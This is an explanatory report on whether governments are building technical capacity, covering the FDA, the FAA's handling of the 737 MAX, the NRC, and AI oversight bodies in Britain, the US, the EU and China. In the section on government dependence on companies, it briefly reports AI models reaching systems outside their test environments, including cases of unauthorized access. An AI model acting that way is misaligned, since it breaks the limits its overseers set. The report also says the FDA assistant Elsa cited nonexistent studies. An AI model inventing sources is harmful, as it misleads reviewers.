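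By November 2026 the FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs and drug developers were finding it harder to deal with, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). It also appeared to have shelved a very fast review program that its previous commissioner had launched (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). In December the agency was again under an acting commissioner, and some analysts expected it to have no permanent one for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

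Approval counts are a poor guide to the effect of the cuts so far, because companies had already tested most of the approved drugs before the cuts began. FDA staff also advise companies on how to design their trials, and if that advice has got worse, the effect may not show up in applications for several years.

Relying on fees also carries a risk. The fee law expires every five years, next in September 2027, and the FDA can't collect the money if Congress misses the deadline. In the past, the FDA prepared layoff notices for thousands of reviewers as the deadline approached, according to the industry group BIO (2026), and some reviewers may leave before they know whether Congress will renew the law.

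### Safer flying

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of dying fell from about one in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. That is nearly a fortyfold improvement, even though the second period includes both 737 MAX crashes. Those crashes were still very large by recent standards. The Senate Commerce Committee puts the rate for 2017, the safest year on record, at 12.2 deaths per billion passengers, which works out at about 50 deaths worldwide. The MAX crashes killed almost seven times as many people.

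Flying became safer under many different regulators, so no single agency can take most of the credit. Jet engines became more reliable, pilots trained in better simulators, and warning systems stopped crews from flying into mountains. But regulators made airlines install those warning systems, starting with the FAA in the 1970s. Passengers in the most dangerous group of countries still face more than 30 times the risk of those in the safest group. Airlines everywhere fly much the same aircraft, so the gap must come from some mixture of airlines, infrastructure and regulators.

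### How Boeing came to approve its own software

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces how the FAA gradually handed over its work on MCAS, the software involved in both crashes. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its language is harsh, but the sequence of events comes from FAA and Boeing records:

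1. Boeing asked the FAA to approve the MAX as a modified 737, so the review concentrated on what had changed.
2. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.
3. At first the FAA kept control of the two main safety analyses that dealt with MCAS.
4. In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful. It could now move the horizontal stabilizer, the part of the tail that tips the nose up or down, by 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked to take MCAS out of the crew manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign.
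5. In December 2016 the FAA accepted the first safety analysis and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the second because it needed corrections, but let Boeing approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft in March.

The certification documents did not make clear to FAA staff that MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing never told the FAA about this result, because no rule required it to. In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training.

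So Boeing was partly responsible for the FAA's ignorance. But the FAA had only 24 engineers overseeing about 1,500 Boeing representatives, which also made it harder to notice what was missing. Like the international panel, the Department of Transportation's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General, blamed "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS on the process rather than on any breach of it.

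The FAA delegated 87% of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing. That share wasn't unusual, since four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018. The FAA's mistake was to delegate the certification of a new function that could crash the aircraft. Witnesses told a committee appointed by the transportation secretary that treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have helped, but House investigators thought a broader review might have caught the problem.

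### What the 2020 reform changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical feature. The FAA can also impose larger fines on companies that pressure employees who act on the agency's behalf, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA has also used boards of outside specialists to look for dangerous new features and check that the right FAA offices have reviewed them, according to a guide from Union College.

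Some of the old problems persisted. Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. The inspector general's office still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule on modified aircraft.

The FAA certified the largest version of the aircraft, the MAX 10, in October 2026. Boeing once expected to deliver the first one in 2023 and now expects to in 2027, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). The delay may reflect a more careful regulator, but Boeing also had to fix an engine de-icing system that could overheat. Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026) reports that the approval triggers new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. Meanwhile, the FAA started delegating again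 in September 2025, when it let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that clear individual aircraft to fly.

### Thorough but slow

No radiation release from an American commercial reactor is known to have killed a member of the public. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a sign of trouble at a plant, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one. The NRC can't take all the credit. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own inspection body, whose ratings affect what plants pay for insurance. Operators also had decades to learn to run much the same reactors.

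Critics of the NRC accept that it is thorough but argue that it is too slow and expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, applied for approval of its first design at the end of 2016. The NRC's technical review took about three and a half years, and it certified the design in 2023. NuScale said it had spent over $500 million and two million hours of labor on the application. The NRC also charged companies about $300 per hour of staff review time.

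Slow licensing explains only part of why the United States built so few reactors. The NRC took four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, but building them took another twelve and cost more than $30 billion. In South Carolina, two utilities abandoned a similar pair in 2017, five years after getting their license. Regulation can also add to construction costs, though, because builders may have to wait for approval of design changes.

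Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024, which cut the hourly charge for advanced reactors roughly in half. In May 2025 an executive order told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The NRC has since rewritten several of its rules:

- Legal hearings on license applications often took years. They will now start while the technical review is under way, and most should finish in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).
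- Companies can use results from military and Energy Department test reactors in their applications, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) explains. They must still show how their own design differs.
- A further proposal, 553 pages long, would overhaul reactor licensing more broadly. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thinks it may be the most consequential such change in a generation.

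The first results are encouraging on speed. In November 2026 the NRC issued its third construction permit of the year for an advanced reactor, and the first in nearly 60 years for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor (NRC 2026). The review met its 18-month schedule. But the permit doesn't allow the plant to operate, and Dow, the chemical company that would host it, hasn't decided whether to build it. It will take many years of operation to learn whether the faster reviews were as good as the slower ones.

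Some of the improvement came before the executive order could have had any effect. The NRC approved a more powerful version of NuScale's reactor in May 2025 after a review of less than two years, partly because it already knew the design. Extra staff can't explain the faster reviews, since the NRC shrank from about 4,000 people in 2010 to under 3,000 in 2024. Priorities, deadlines and familiarity probably mattered more.

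### Can a regulator rebuild its expertise?

The FDA's experience suggests that a government can rebuild technical capacity if it provides money and a clear mandate, though this takes time. In 1995 GAO warned that the full effects of the fee law might not show for several years, because the FDA had to hire and train people first.

The 737 MAX supports a more pessimistic view, that expertise moves from regulators to industry as products become more complex. The people who understand a new system best are usually those who designed it, and the regulator comes to depend on them. After batteries caught fire on Boeing's 787 in 2013, accident investigators found that the FAA had missed a weakness in Boeing's safety assessment for that aircraft too.

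These views conflict less than they seem to, because the FDA can test drugs more easily than the FAA can test airliners. A randomized trial measures what a drug does to patients, so the FDA can approve one without fully understanding how it works. The FAA can't do the same with an airliner, because its standard for a catastrophic system failure is about one in a billion flight hours and no test program could run long enough to check that. Boeing made nearly 1,000 test flights with the MAX 10, which is far too few (Boeing 2026). The FAA has to analyze the design instead, which requires much of the designers' knowledge.

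The FAA can acquire this knowledge when it makes the effort. Its staff spent more than 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of one person's work, reviewing the 737 MAX before letting it fly again. But it had 20 months, during which the aircraft was grounded and under worldwide scrutiny. It does not have the staff to review every new function that closely.

The evidence is mixed on whether industry funding has led the FDA to favor industry. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* cites work showing that large, experienced companies used to get faster reviews, but that this advantage shrank after the fee law. Other studies found that company characteristics had little effect, or that high-status firms still got faster approvals.

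### What new technologies lack

Medicines, airliners and reactors have been easier to govern partly because their designs are fairly stable. A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, the 737 dates from 1967, and all the large American power reactors in service are cooled by water. This gives regulators time to learn from experience, and what they learn stays useful.

All three industries also report problems routinely. Doctors and drug companies send the FDA reports of side effects, and reactor operators must report safety events to the NRC. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. But regulators do not always act on the information they have. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that airliners and helicopters had come close to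 each other around the same airport over 15,000 times in just over three years. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

Newer technologies give regulators fewer of these advantages. The last commercial gas-cooled reactor in the United States closed in 1989, so few people at the NRC can have worked on one. New AI oversight bodies are worse off in most respects. Developers replace their leading models within months, and the same model may both write software and give medical advice. There is no equivalent of a randomized trial to show that a model is safe in all its uses, and companies do not have to report most failures.

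Governments could fix some of this within a year or two, if they wanted to, by requiring companies to report AI incidents. The lack of stable designs is much harder to make up for. People already use AI so heavily that experience accumulates very quickly, but much of it concerns models that will soon be obsolete.

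## How much capacity have governments built to oversee AI?

At the start of 2023, no Western government had a body for testing advanced AI models. By late 2026, Britain's testing body had more than 100 technical staff, and the European Union could demand access to models and fine the companies that make them. Capacity has risen quickly, though from almost nothing. It has probably not kept up with the demand for oversight, especially in the United States, where the testing center's budget has stayed at about $10 million a year while private investment in AI has risen sharply.

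### Two institutes founded in the same month

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a small nonprofit now called METR tested whether the model could act dangerously on its own. In April, Britain announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, later reported that the responsible department had only one specialist in frontier AI research when the work began. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

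Britain's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, the British technology department. It also wrote Inspect, free software for testing AI models, which people in other countries now use. The institute says its technical staff include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that its special structure lets it operate like a startup. Its hiring is an exception to the British government's trouble recruiting digital staff. A government can apparently hire scarce specialists for one small organization if it makes that organization a priority, but it is less clear that it could do the same for a whole civil service.

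Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to inspect a model. In 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had yet to provide the early access to models that Britain expected after its 2023 AI summit. The institute now has access agreements with the major developers, but a company could decline to renew one.

The United States also announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside NIST, the federal standards agency. The commerce secretary turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and it has since changed its name again to fit President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's current duties. The center tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies, and studies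 Chinese models. It is also supposed to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology, so not all of its budget pays for oversight.

Formally, the American center has had good access to developers' models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order in June 2026 encouraged developers to give the government 30 days of access to a model before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had specified 90 days. Three months after the order, the framework for this testing was still confidential, and advocacy groups' *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president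 to publish it.

The center's leadership has been unstable. It hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days, and the next director resigned after a few months, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The head of NIST now runs it as acting director. Former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics worry that the White House could soften findings that companies dislike. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention, and both could happen.

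The Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress began asking why. The center seems to have stopped only in part. NIST lists guidance that the center issued under its newest name, including a draft on testing how much AI helps people do dangerous things. But the recent assessments on that list that name a model cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. The center may still be testing American models and keeping the results private. That could help the government, but outsiders can't judge how good the work is.

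Congress allocated $10 million to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), while IFP, a Washington think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration wants to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories from $844 million to $729 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the center a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

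Britain already spends roughly $80 million a year on its AI institute, about eight times as much as the United States. In October 2026 it promised the institute a further £120 million ($161 million), about twice that annual budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It also promised £100 million for a laboratory to work on AI and biosecurity.

### Legal powers in Brussels and Beijing

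The European Commission set up its AI Office in January 2024 to oversee general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Developers' obligations began in August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now request documents, obtain access to models, impose fines and order companies to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

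The office has fewer people than these powers might suggest. It told the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The trade publication Forkast puts the total at about 165 after a later expansion. But only about 35 people work on enforcement, according to the nonprofit SaferAI, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that another nonprofit, Pour Demain, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. For comparison, the FAA's 24 engineers were too few to oversee one company, Boeing.

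A panel of 60 independent experts will advise the office, which should help with unfamiliar technical questions. But advisers can't do the daily work of reading companies' reports and following up on them.

National governments have been slower. The AI Act gave them until August 2, 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce their share of the rules. Denmark did so in time, but most member states missed the deadline. Italy was more than six weeks late in passing its national AI law, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls the first in the EU. A year after the deadline, the European Commission still said in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that effective enforcement would depend on states naming authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

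Naming an authority is one of the easiest parts of enforcing a law. A government may miss the deadline because of a political dispute over which agency gets the job, rather than a lack of engineers, but companies face the same lack of enforcement either way. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, partly because the technical standards and testing bodies were not ready.

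China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, took its present form in 2014 and mostly policed online content. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the agency before launch. It registered 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Companies test their own models, and regulators can then test them again.

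China can keep a product off the market, which neither the British nor the American body can do. But many of its test questions concern politically forbidden content, and a model could answer them all acceptably and still help someone build a weapon. China also regulates other aspects of AI, and in March 2025 it finalized rules requiring labels on AI-generated content. A separate network of Chinese research institutions, launched in 2025, studies the more extreme risks and represents China abroad, but it isn't a regulator.

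| Body | Founded | Latest size | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Over 100 technical staff, roughly $80 million a year | Voluntary agreements |
| US center (CAISSI) | November 2023 | $10–15 million a year | Voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | About 165 staff | Can demand it since August 2026 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | 2014 (AI registration since 2023) | No separate figure for AI | Registration before public launch |

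### Is demand growing faster?

Stanford HAI estimates that US private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, up from the $109.1 billion in its previous annual report for 2024. The American center's budget of $10 million a year is about $1 for every $29,000 of that investment. The budget was much the same in 2024, so its ratio to private investment fell by over 60% in a year.

Investment is a crude measure of the demand for oversight, because most of it pays for chips and buildings, and a regulator doesn't need twice as many inspectors when a company doubles the size of its data center. There are also few companies at the frontier. SaferAI's policy lead, Chloé Touzet, argues that the AI Office should concentrate its limited staff on them, which seems sensible. A good team of 35 might supervise five companies fairly well, but it could not supervise everyone who builds a product on their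 models.

The pace of releases is a better guide to the workload. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026 and GLM-5.3 on August 14, 59 days later. If a company kept to that schedule, an institute that tested each new model for 30 days would spend about half the year on that company alone. The institute can save effort by reusing its tests, and Britain's free testing software helps other governments save effort too.

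Thorough tests cost more than quick ones. The British institute has warned that evaluations with a small computing budget can understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An AI agent that fails a hacking task after an hour may succeed if it can keep trying for a day. An underfunded institute may therefore test fewer models and wrongly report that the ones it tests are safe.

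Governments still depend on companies for much of what they know about AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases of unauthorized access (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies deserve credit for disclosing these incidents, but a regulator that relies on disclosures can't easily tell how many problems it has missed. Congress relies on industry too. Stanford HAI found that companies supplied 37% of witnesses at congressional AI hearings in 2025, while universities supplied 15%.

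There is a reasonable case for optimism. Britain went from one specialist to over 100 in about three years, less time than the FDA took to double its number of drug reviewers. Early hires may also be the most valuable, since a government with no experts can't tell which questions to ask. California now requires large developers to report serious incidents, which should give governments more information without requiring many more staff. If demand leveled off, another three years of growth like Britain's could close much of the gap.

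But demand shows no sign of leveling off, and the growth rates since 2023 look high because the starting point was close to zero. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had almost 3,000 staff in 2024, for fewer than 100 power reactors of familiar types. The three Western AI bodies together have perhaps a tenth as many, for a technology that is changing much faster.

### Auditors that companies hire for themselves

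On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Mascellino describes four layers of control that each should set up:

- Controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
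- An independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them.
- An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord set no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for the controls, and it will aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work.

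The companies' commitments under the accord are voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By early November, the administration had not said how it would check compliance.

Private auditors could add a good deal of scrutiny. They can pay market salaries, which American agencies can't, and they can start within weeks instead of waiting for Congress. They would also train people a government might later hire. A working audit industry would make it easier to turn the accord's measures into law, which the accord says may eventually make sense.

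However, the accord currently adds very little to *public* capacity. The auditors report to the company's board, not to the government. Officials will know more only if they can see the reports and have enough expertise to find the weak points. Even the FAA, which had legal authority over the people it delegated to at Boeing, missed what MCAS could do. Auditors may also compete with governments for the same few specialists, which would weaken public bodies.

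Who pays the auditor matters a lot. Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this with industrial polluters in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit whatever the true level was. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

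AI companies are choosing their own auditors, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. These auditors may be more honest than Gujarat's were, since they have reputations to protect and many people are watching. But judging whether a model is safe is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, so a lenient AI auditor would be harder to catch. Britain's institute or the American center could repeat some of the audits if they had the money and the right.

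The EU's arrangement is closer to the reformed version. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to use outside evaluators in many cases and to send the AI Office a report on the risks of their most advanced models. The companies still choose the evaluators, but the AI Office receives the results and can demand more information or test the models itself, so private evaluation reduces the work of public oversight without replacing it.

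### Could AI make governments more capable?

Governments might also keep up by using AI themselves. A regulator with AI tools could look for patterns in thousands of safety reports, draft rules and guidance faster, and replace old software without waiting years for a contractor. Nextgov reported in August 2025 that the Trump administration hoped AI could make up for some of its staff losses.

There are plenty of encouraging anecdotes about government use of AI. An official at the National Institutes of Health said AI had let researchers learn within days instead of months that an idea didn't work (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). A State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week.

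Formal trials give similar numbers, but most of them also rely on what users say:

- The British government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants for three months in late 2024. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or a little over two hours a week.
- Pennsylvania gave ChatGPT to 175 state employees in 2024. They reported saving 95 minutes on days when they used it.
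- Britain's Department for Business and Trade, which studied 1,000 Copilot licenses over the same months as the larger trial, also observed people doing set tasks. Copilot helped with summaries and emails, but users analyzed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately than people without it. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive.

People are not very good at judging how much time a tool saves them. In a randomized trial by METR in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools are much better now, so the trial is weak evidence of how useful current ones are, but it is still a good reason to time the work instead of asking people about it.

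The federal workforce has shrunk by about 12% since 2024. If the State Department's estimate of two hours saved per week (5% of a 40-hour week) held for every remaining employee, and they spent that time on equally useful work, the government would recover about a third of the labor it lost, though not necessarily the expertise. The potential gains are probably larger now, because the trials used assistants from 2024 and today's AI agents can complete long tasks on their own.

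Some analytical work can also be checked directly. The British government built a tool called Consult to sort the public's replies to proposed policies, and tried it on about 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Officials compared its results with their own and found them nearly identical. A regulator that gets tens of thousands of comments on a draft rule could save months with such a tool.

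### Slow steps and scarce reviewers

*AI in government* (Lewis, 2026) argues that institutions have to change before AI can help them much. For example, the Office of Personnel Management could use AI to extract data from scanned retirement files, but it keeps the paper records underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania. If employees still have to fetch and handle them, retirees will wait almost as long as before.

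If AI speeds up the steps that take up a share *p* of a process's time by a factor of *s*, the process takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of its original time. If reading and drafting make up 30% of the time and AI does them ten times faster, the process takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 73% as long. Even instant reading and drafting would leave it at 70%, because the other steps, such as fetching files and waiting for approvals, take as long as before.

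Lewis also describes obstacles that affect other government software projects. Agencies outsource most IT work and often let the contractor define the problem too. Budget rules push them to spend their full allocation, so cheaper technology doesn't necessarily save taxpayers money. Data sits in hundreds of thousands of separate systems, each with its own owner and security rules. The American center can at least help with purchasing, since it has an agreement to evaluate models for USAi, a shared AI platform for federal agencies.

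Better models will overcome only some of these obstacles. AI can increasingly rewrite old software and clean up data, but it can't decide which of two agencies owns a database or make an official act on a warning. The FAA, for example, failed to act on a warning before the 2025 collision near Washington.

Lizka Vaintrob worries more about governments moving too slowly. In *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Vaintrob argues that the US government is adopting AI more slowly than private companies because of cumbersome procurement, old systems and a shortage of technical staff. If the gap keeps growing, the government may be unable to respond to problems that AI causes. It may also rush to adopt powerful systems in a crisis, without the experience to use them safely. Vaintrob recommends removing needless barriers and hiring technical people now, while preparing for the possibility that the government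 won't catch up.

Lewis and Vaintrob disagree less than they seem to. Lewis wants agencies to learn through small, low-risk pilots, which are also a good way to avoid rushed adoption later. They disagree mainly about how much time agencies have. Lewis expects AI to affect government gradually. If that is wrong, an agency that waits for institutional reform could fall far behind the companies it oversees.

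Using AI also creates work, because somebody has to check the output. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said at an event in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore." Rojas would instead give AI agents as few permissions as possible and monitor them continuously. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued for human review at the same event.

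Rojas's approach is reasonable for routine tasks where mistakes are easy to notice and reverse, but much less suitable for safety decisions, where a wrong answer can look just like a right one. When the FDA introduced an AI assistant called Elsa in 2025, its commissioner said one reviewer had finished a task in six minutes that used to take two or three days. Some FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that didn't exist. An agency that has replaced its expert reviewers with Elsa probably won't catch the invented studies those reviewers would have caught.

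## What measurements would tell a real trend from noise?

A good measure of technical capacity would be an unannounced test of how well an agency does its work, kept equally difficult from year to year. Few such tests exist. Most of the evidence is about staff numbers, opinions or spectacular failures, all of which can change while capacity stays the same.

### Five tests for a trend

Anyone who claims that state capacity is rising or falling should be able to answer these questions:

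- *Did the definition stay the same?* Britain came first in an international index of civil services, according to the Institute for Government's *UK comes top of the 2019 International Civil Service Effectiveness Index* (2019), and joint sixth in its successor in 2024. But the index had grown from 38 countries to 120 and changed its method, so this is no evidence that British officials got worse. One remedy is to recalculate the old scores with the new method, as a business lobby did for its 2021 scores in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Global Rule of Law and Business Dashboard 2026* (2026).
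- *Is the change larger than the margin of error?* Most changes in the Worldwide Governance Indicators are not. Checking many measures also produces false alarms. If 20 measures haven't really changed, about two will still appear to have changed at the 90% level.
- *Do measures with different weaknesses agree?* Two opinion surveys may share a bias, but a survey and a payroll record probably don't.
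- *Does the count still cover the same things?* NASA's total cost overruns fell by 63% in two years mainly because three projects left the count.
- *Is there a link to results?* Nearly 70% of the indicators used to assess financial reforms in Malawi measured changes in form, not whether the system worked, according to the World Bank's *The Foundations* (2026).

The fall in US federal staff since January 2025 is far too large to be noise, and several counts show it. There is still little evidence that it has made results worse.

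### The outages of November 2026

Striking failures are poor evidence of a trend. Over six days in November 2026, Microsoft's email failed, the FAA grounded every flight in the United States for four hours, Chase customers couldn't access their money, and several Apple services and the National Security Agency had outages. Many people suspected a common cause.

Nobody has found a common cause for the outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. Microsoft cited a failed server upgrade and Apple a faulty internal update. The FAA's early investigation pointed to two sites, including one in Arkansas where a contractor had been installing a new router.

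The Poisson distribution gives the chance of such a cluster if outages are independent and happen at a steady average rate. If there are λ outages a week on average, the chance of exactly *k* in a given week is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Gioino (2026), in *The whole internet screams at once*, provides the numbers. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about online services, defines a large outage as one with more than 50,000 US reports about one company in a day. It sees a little more than one a week, and counted four that week. With λ = 1.2, the chance of four or more is:

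1 − e^(−1.2) × (1 + 1.2 + 1.2²/2 + 1.2³/6) = 3.4%

With 52 weeks in a year, we should expect one or two weeks like this every year. People also notice clusters that don't start on a Monday. About 12% of large outages would be followed by at least three more within seven days, which makes seven or eight clusters a year, though some would overlap.

Large outages cluster a little more than the formula predicts. The previous year had two weeks with more than four large outages, while the formula predicts one such week about every two and a half years. One was Christmas week, so the average rate probably varies with the season. This makes the November cluster even less surprising.

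The calculation doesn't rule out a common cause. Senator Mark Warner blamed companies' rush to patch software flaws that AI tools now find very quickly, and patching could cause more outages without anyone coordinating them. If so, the rate should stay high. At 1.2 large outages a week, we would expect about 14 in twelve weeks, and usually between 7 and 22. If patching had doubled the rate, we would expect about 29, so a twelve-week count would be much more informative than a single bad week. In Downdetector's longer record, however, outages have become rarer since about 2022, leaving aside the pandemic years.

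Deciding afterwards what belongs in a cluster can also make it look more impressive. *FAA, NSA, Banks, Apple Pay, Outages* (Sellers, 2026) counted about eight failures in the same six days, including problems with the website of the hotel chain Marriott. But if Marriott counts, the normal rate must also include every similar failure at every similar company. Downdetector flags problems at 16 US services on a typical day.

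Most of these failures were at private companies, so they provide little evidence about government. The FAA blamed its own on unstable old equipment, which is a real weakness, but one that developed before the equipment failed. A failure can reveal that an agency is weak without showing when it became weak.

### Letters to streets that don't exist

A more direct way to measure competence is to give every government the same task and compare how well they do it. For *Letter Grading Government Efficiency* (2014), Chong, La Porta and colleagues sent ten letters to each of 159 countries between December 2010 and February 2011, two to each of the five largest cities. Each address had a real city and postcode but an invented business and street, with the streets named after Nobel laureates in economics and famous composers.

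The researchers made up the street names because a mail carrier might deliver a letter with a real one to whoever lived there. They couldn't have told a letter lost this way from one that was thrown away. Each envelope carried a request to return it to Dartmouth College in New Hampshire if it was undeliverable. It held only one page, to give postal workers little reason to look for something to steal.

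All the countries in the experiment had agreed under an international convention to return undeliverable letters within a month, and the United States paid for the return. Nobody could demand a bribe from an absent sender, and nobody had a political reason to keep or return the letter. The experiment therefore measured competence at a simple job, and corruption and policy affected its results much less than they affect those of an opinion survey.

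| Countries | Letters returned | Returned within 90 days | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 159 | 59% | 35% | 228 |
| High income | 85% | 60% | 126 |
| Upper middle income | 67% | 43% | 196 |
| Lower middle income | 56% | 30% | 246 |
| Low income | 32% | 9% | 336 |

The averages count letters that never came back as arriving on February 4, 2012, when the researchers stopped checking. Of the ten letters sent to each country, all came back from 21 countries, including Canada, Germany and Japan, but also Algeria and Uruguay. None came back from 16, including Russia, Egypt and Nigeria. Britain returned nine, but only two of them within 90 days.

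Governments that were better at returning foreign letters also tended to be more accountable and less corrupt. A sensible government in a poor country might neglect this task, but the pattern held even when Chong and colleagues compared countries with similar incomes. The share of letters returned had a correlation of 0.56 with a commercial rating of bureaucratic quality.

They then looked for what explained the differences, using this equation:

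ln(1 + r × S / L) = constant + a × technology + b × management + α × ln(K / L)

- r is the share of letters returned.
- S is the number of wrongly addressed letters a country handles.
- L is the number of postal staff.
- K is the number of letter boxes, which stands for equipment.

Equipment and technology explained about 30% of the variation. The most useful technology was a postcode database that included street names, because a sorting machine could then spot a false street name. Output per worker was 155% higher where the database was one standard deviation better. It was 108% higher where experts rated the bureaucracy one standard deviation more professional, roughly the difference between India and Japan. Hiring on merit was an important part of this, while public sector pay had no significant effect.

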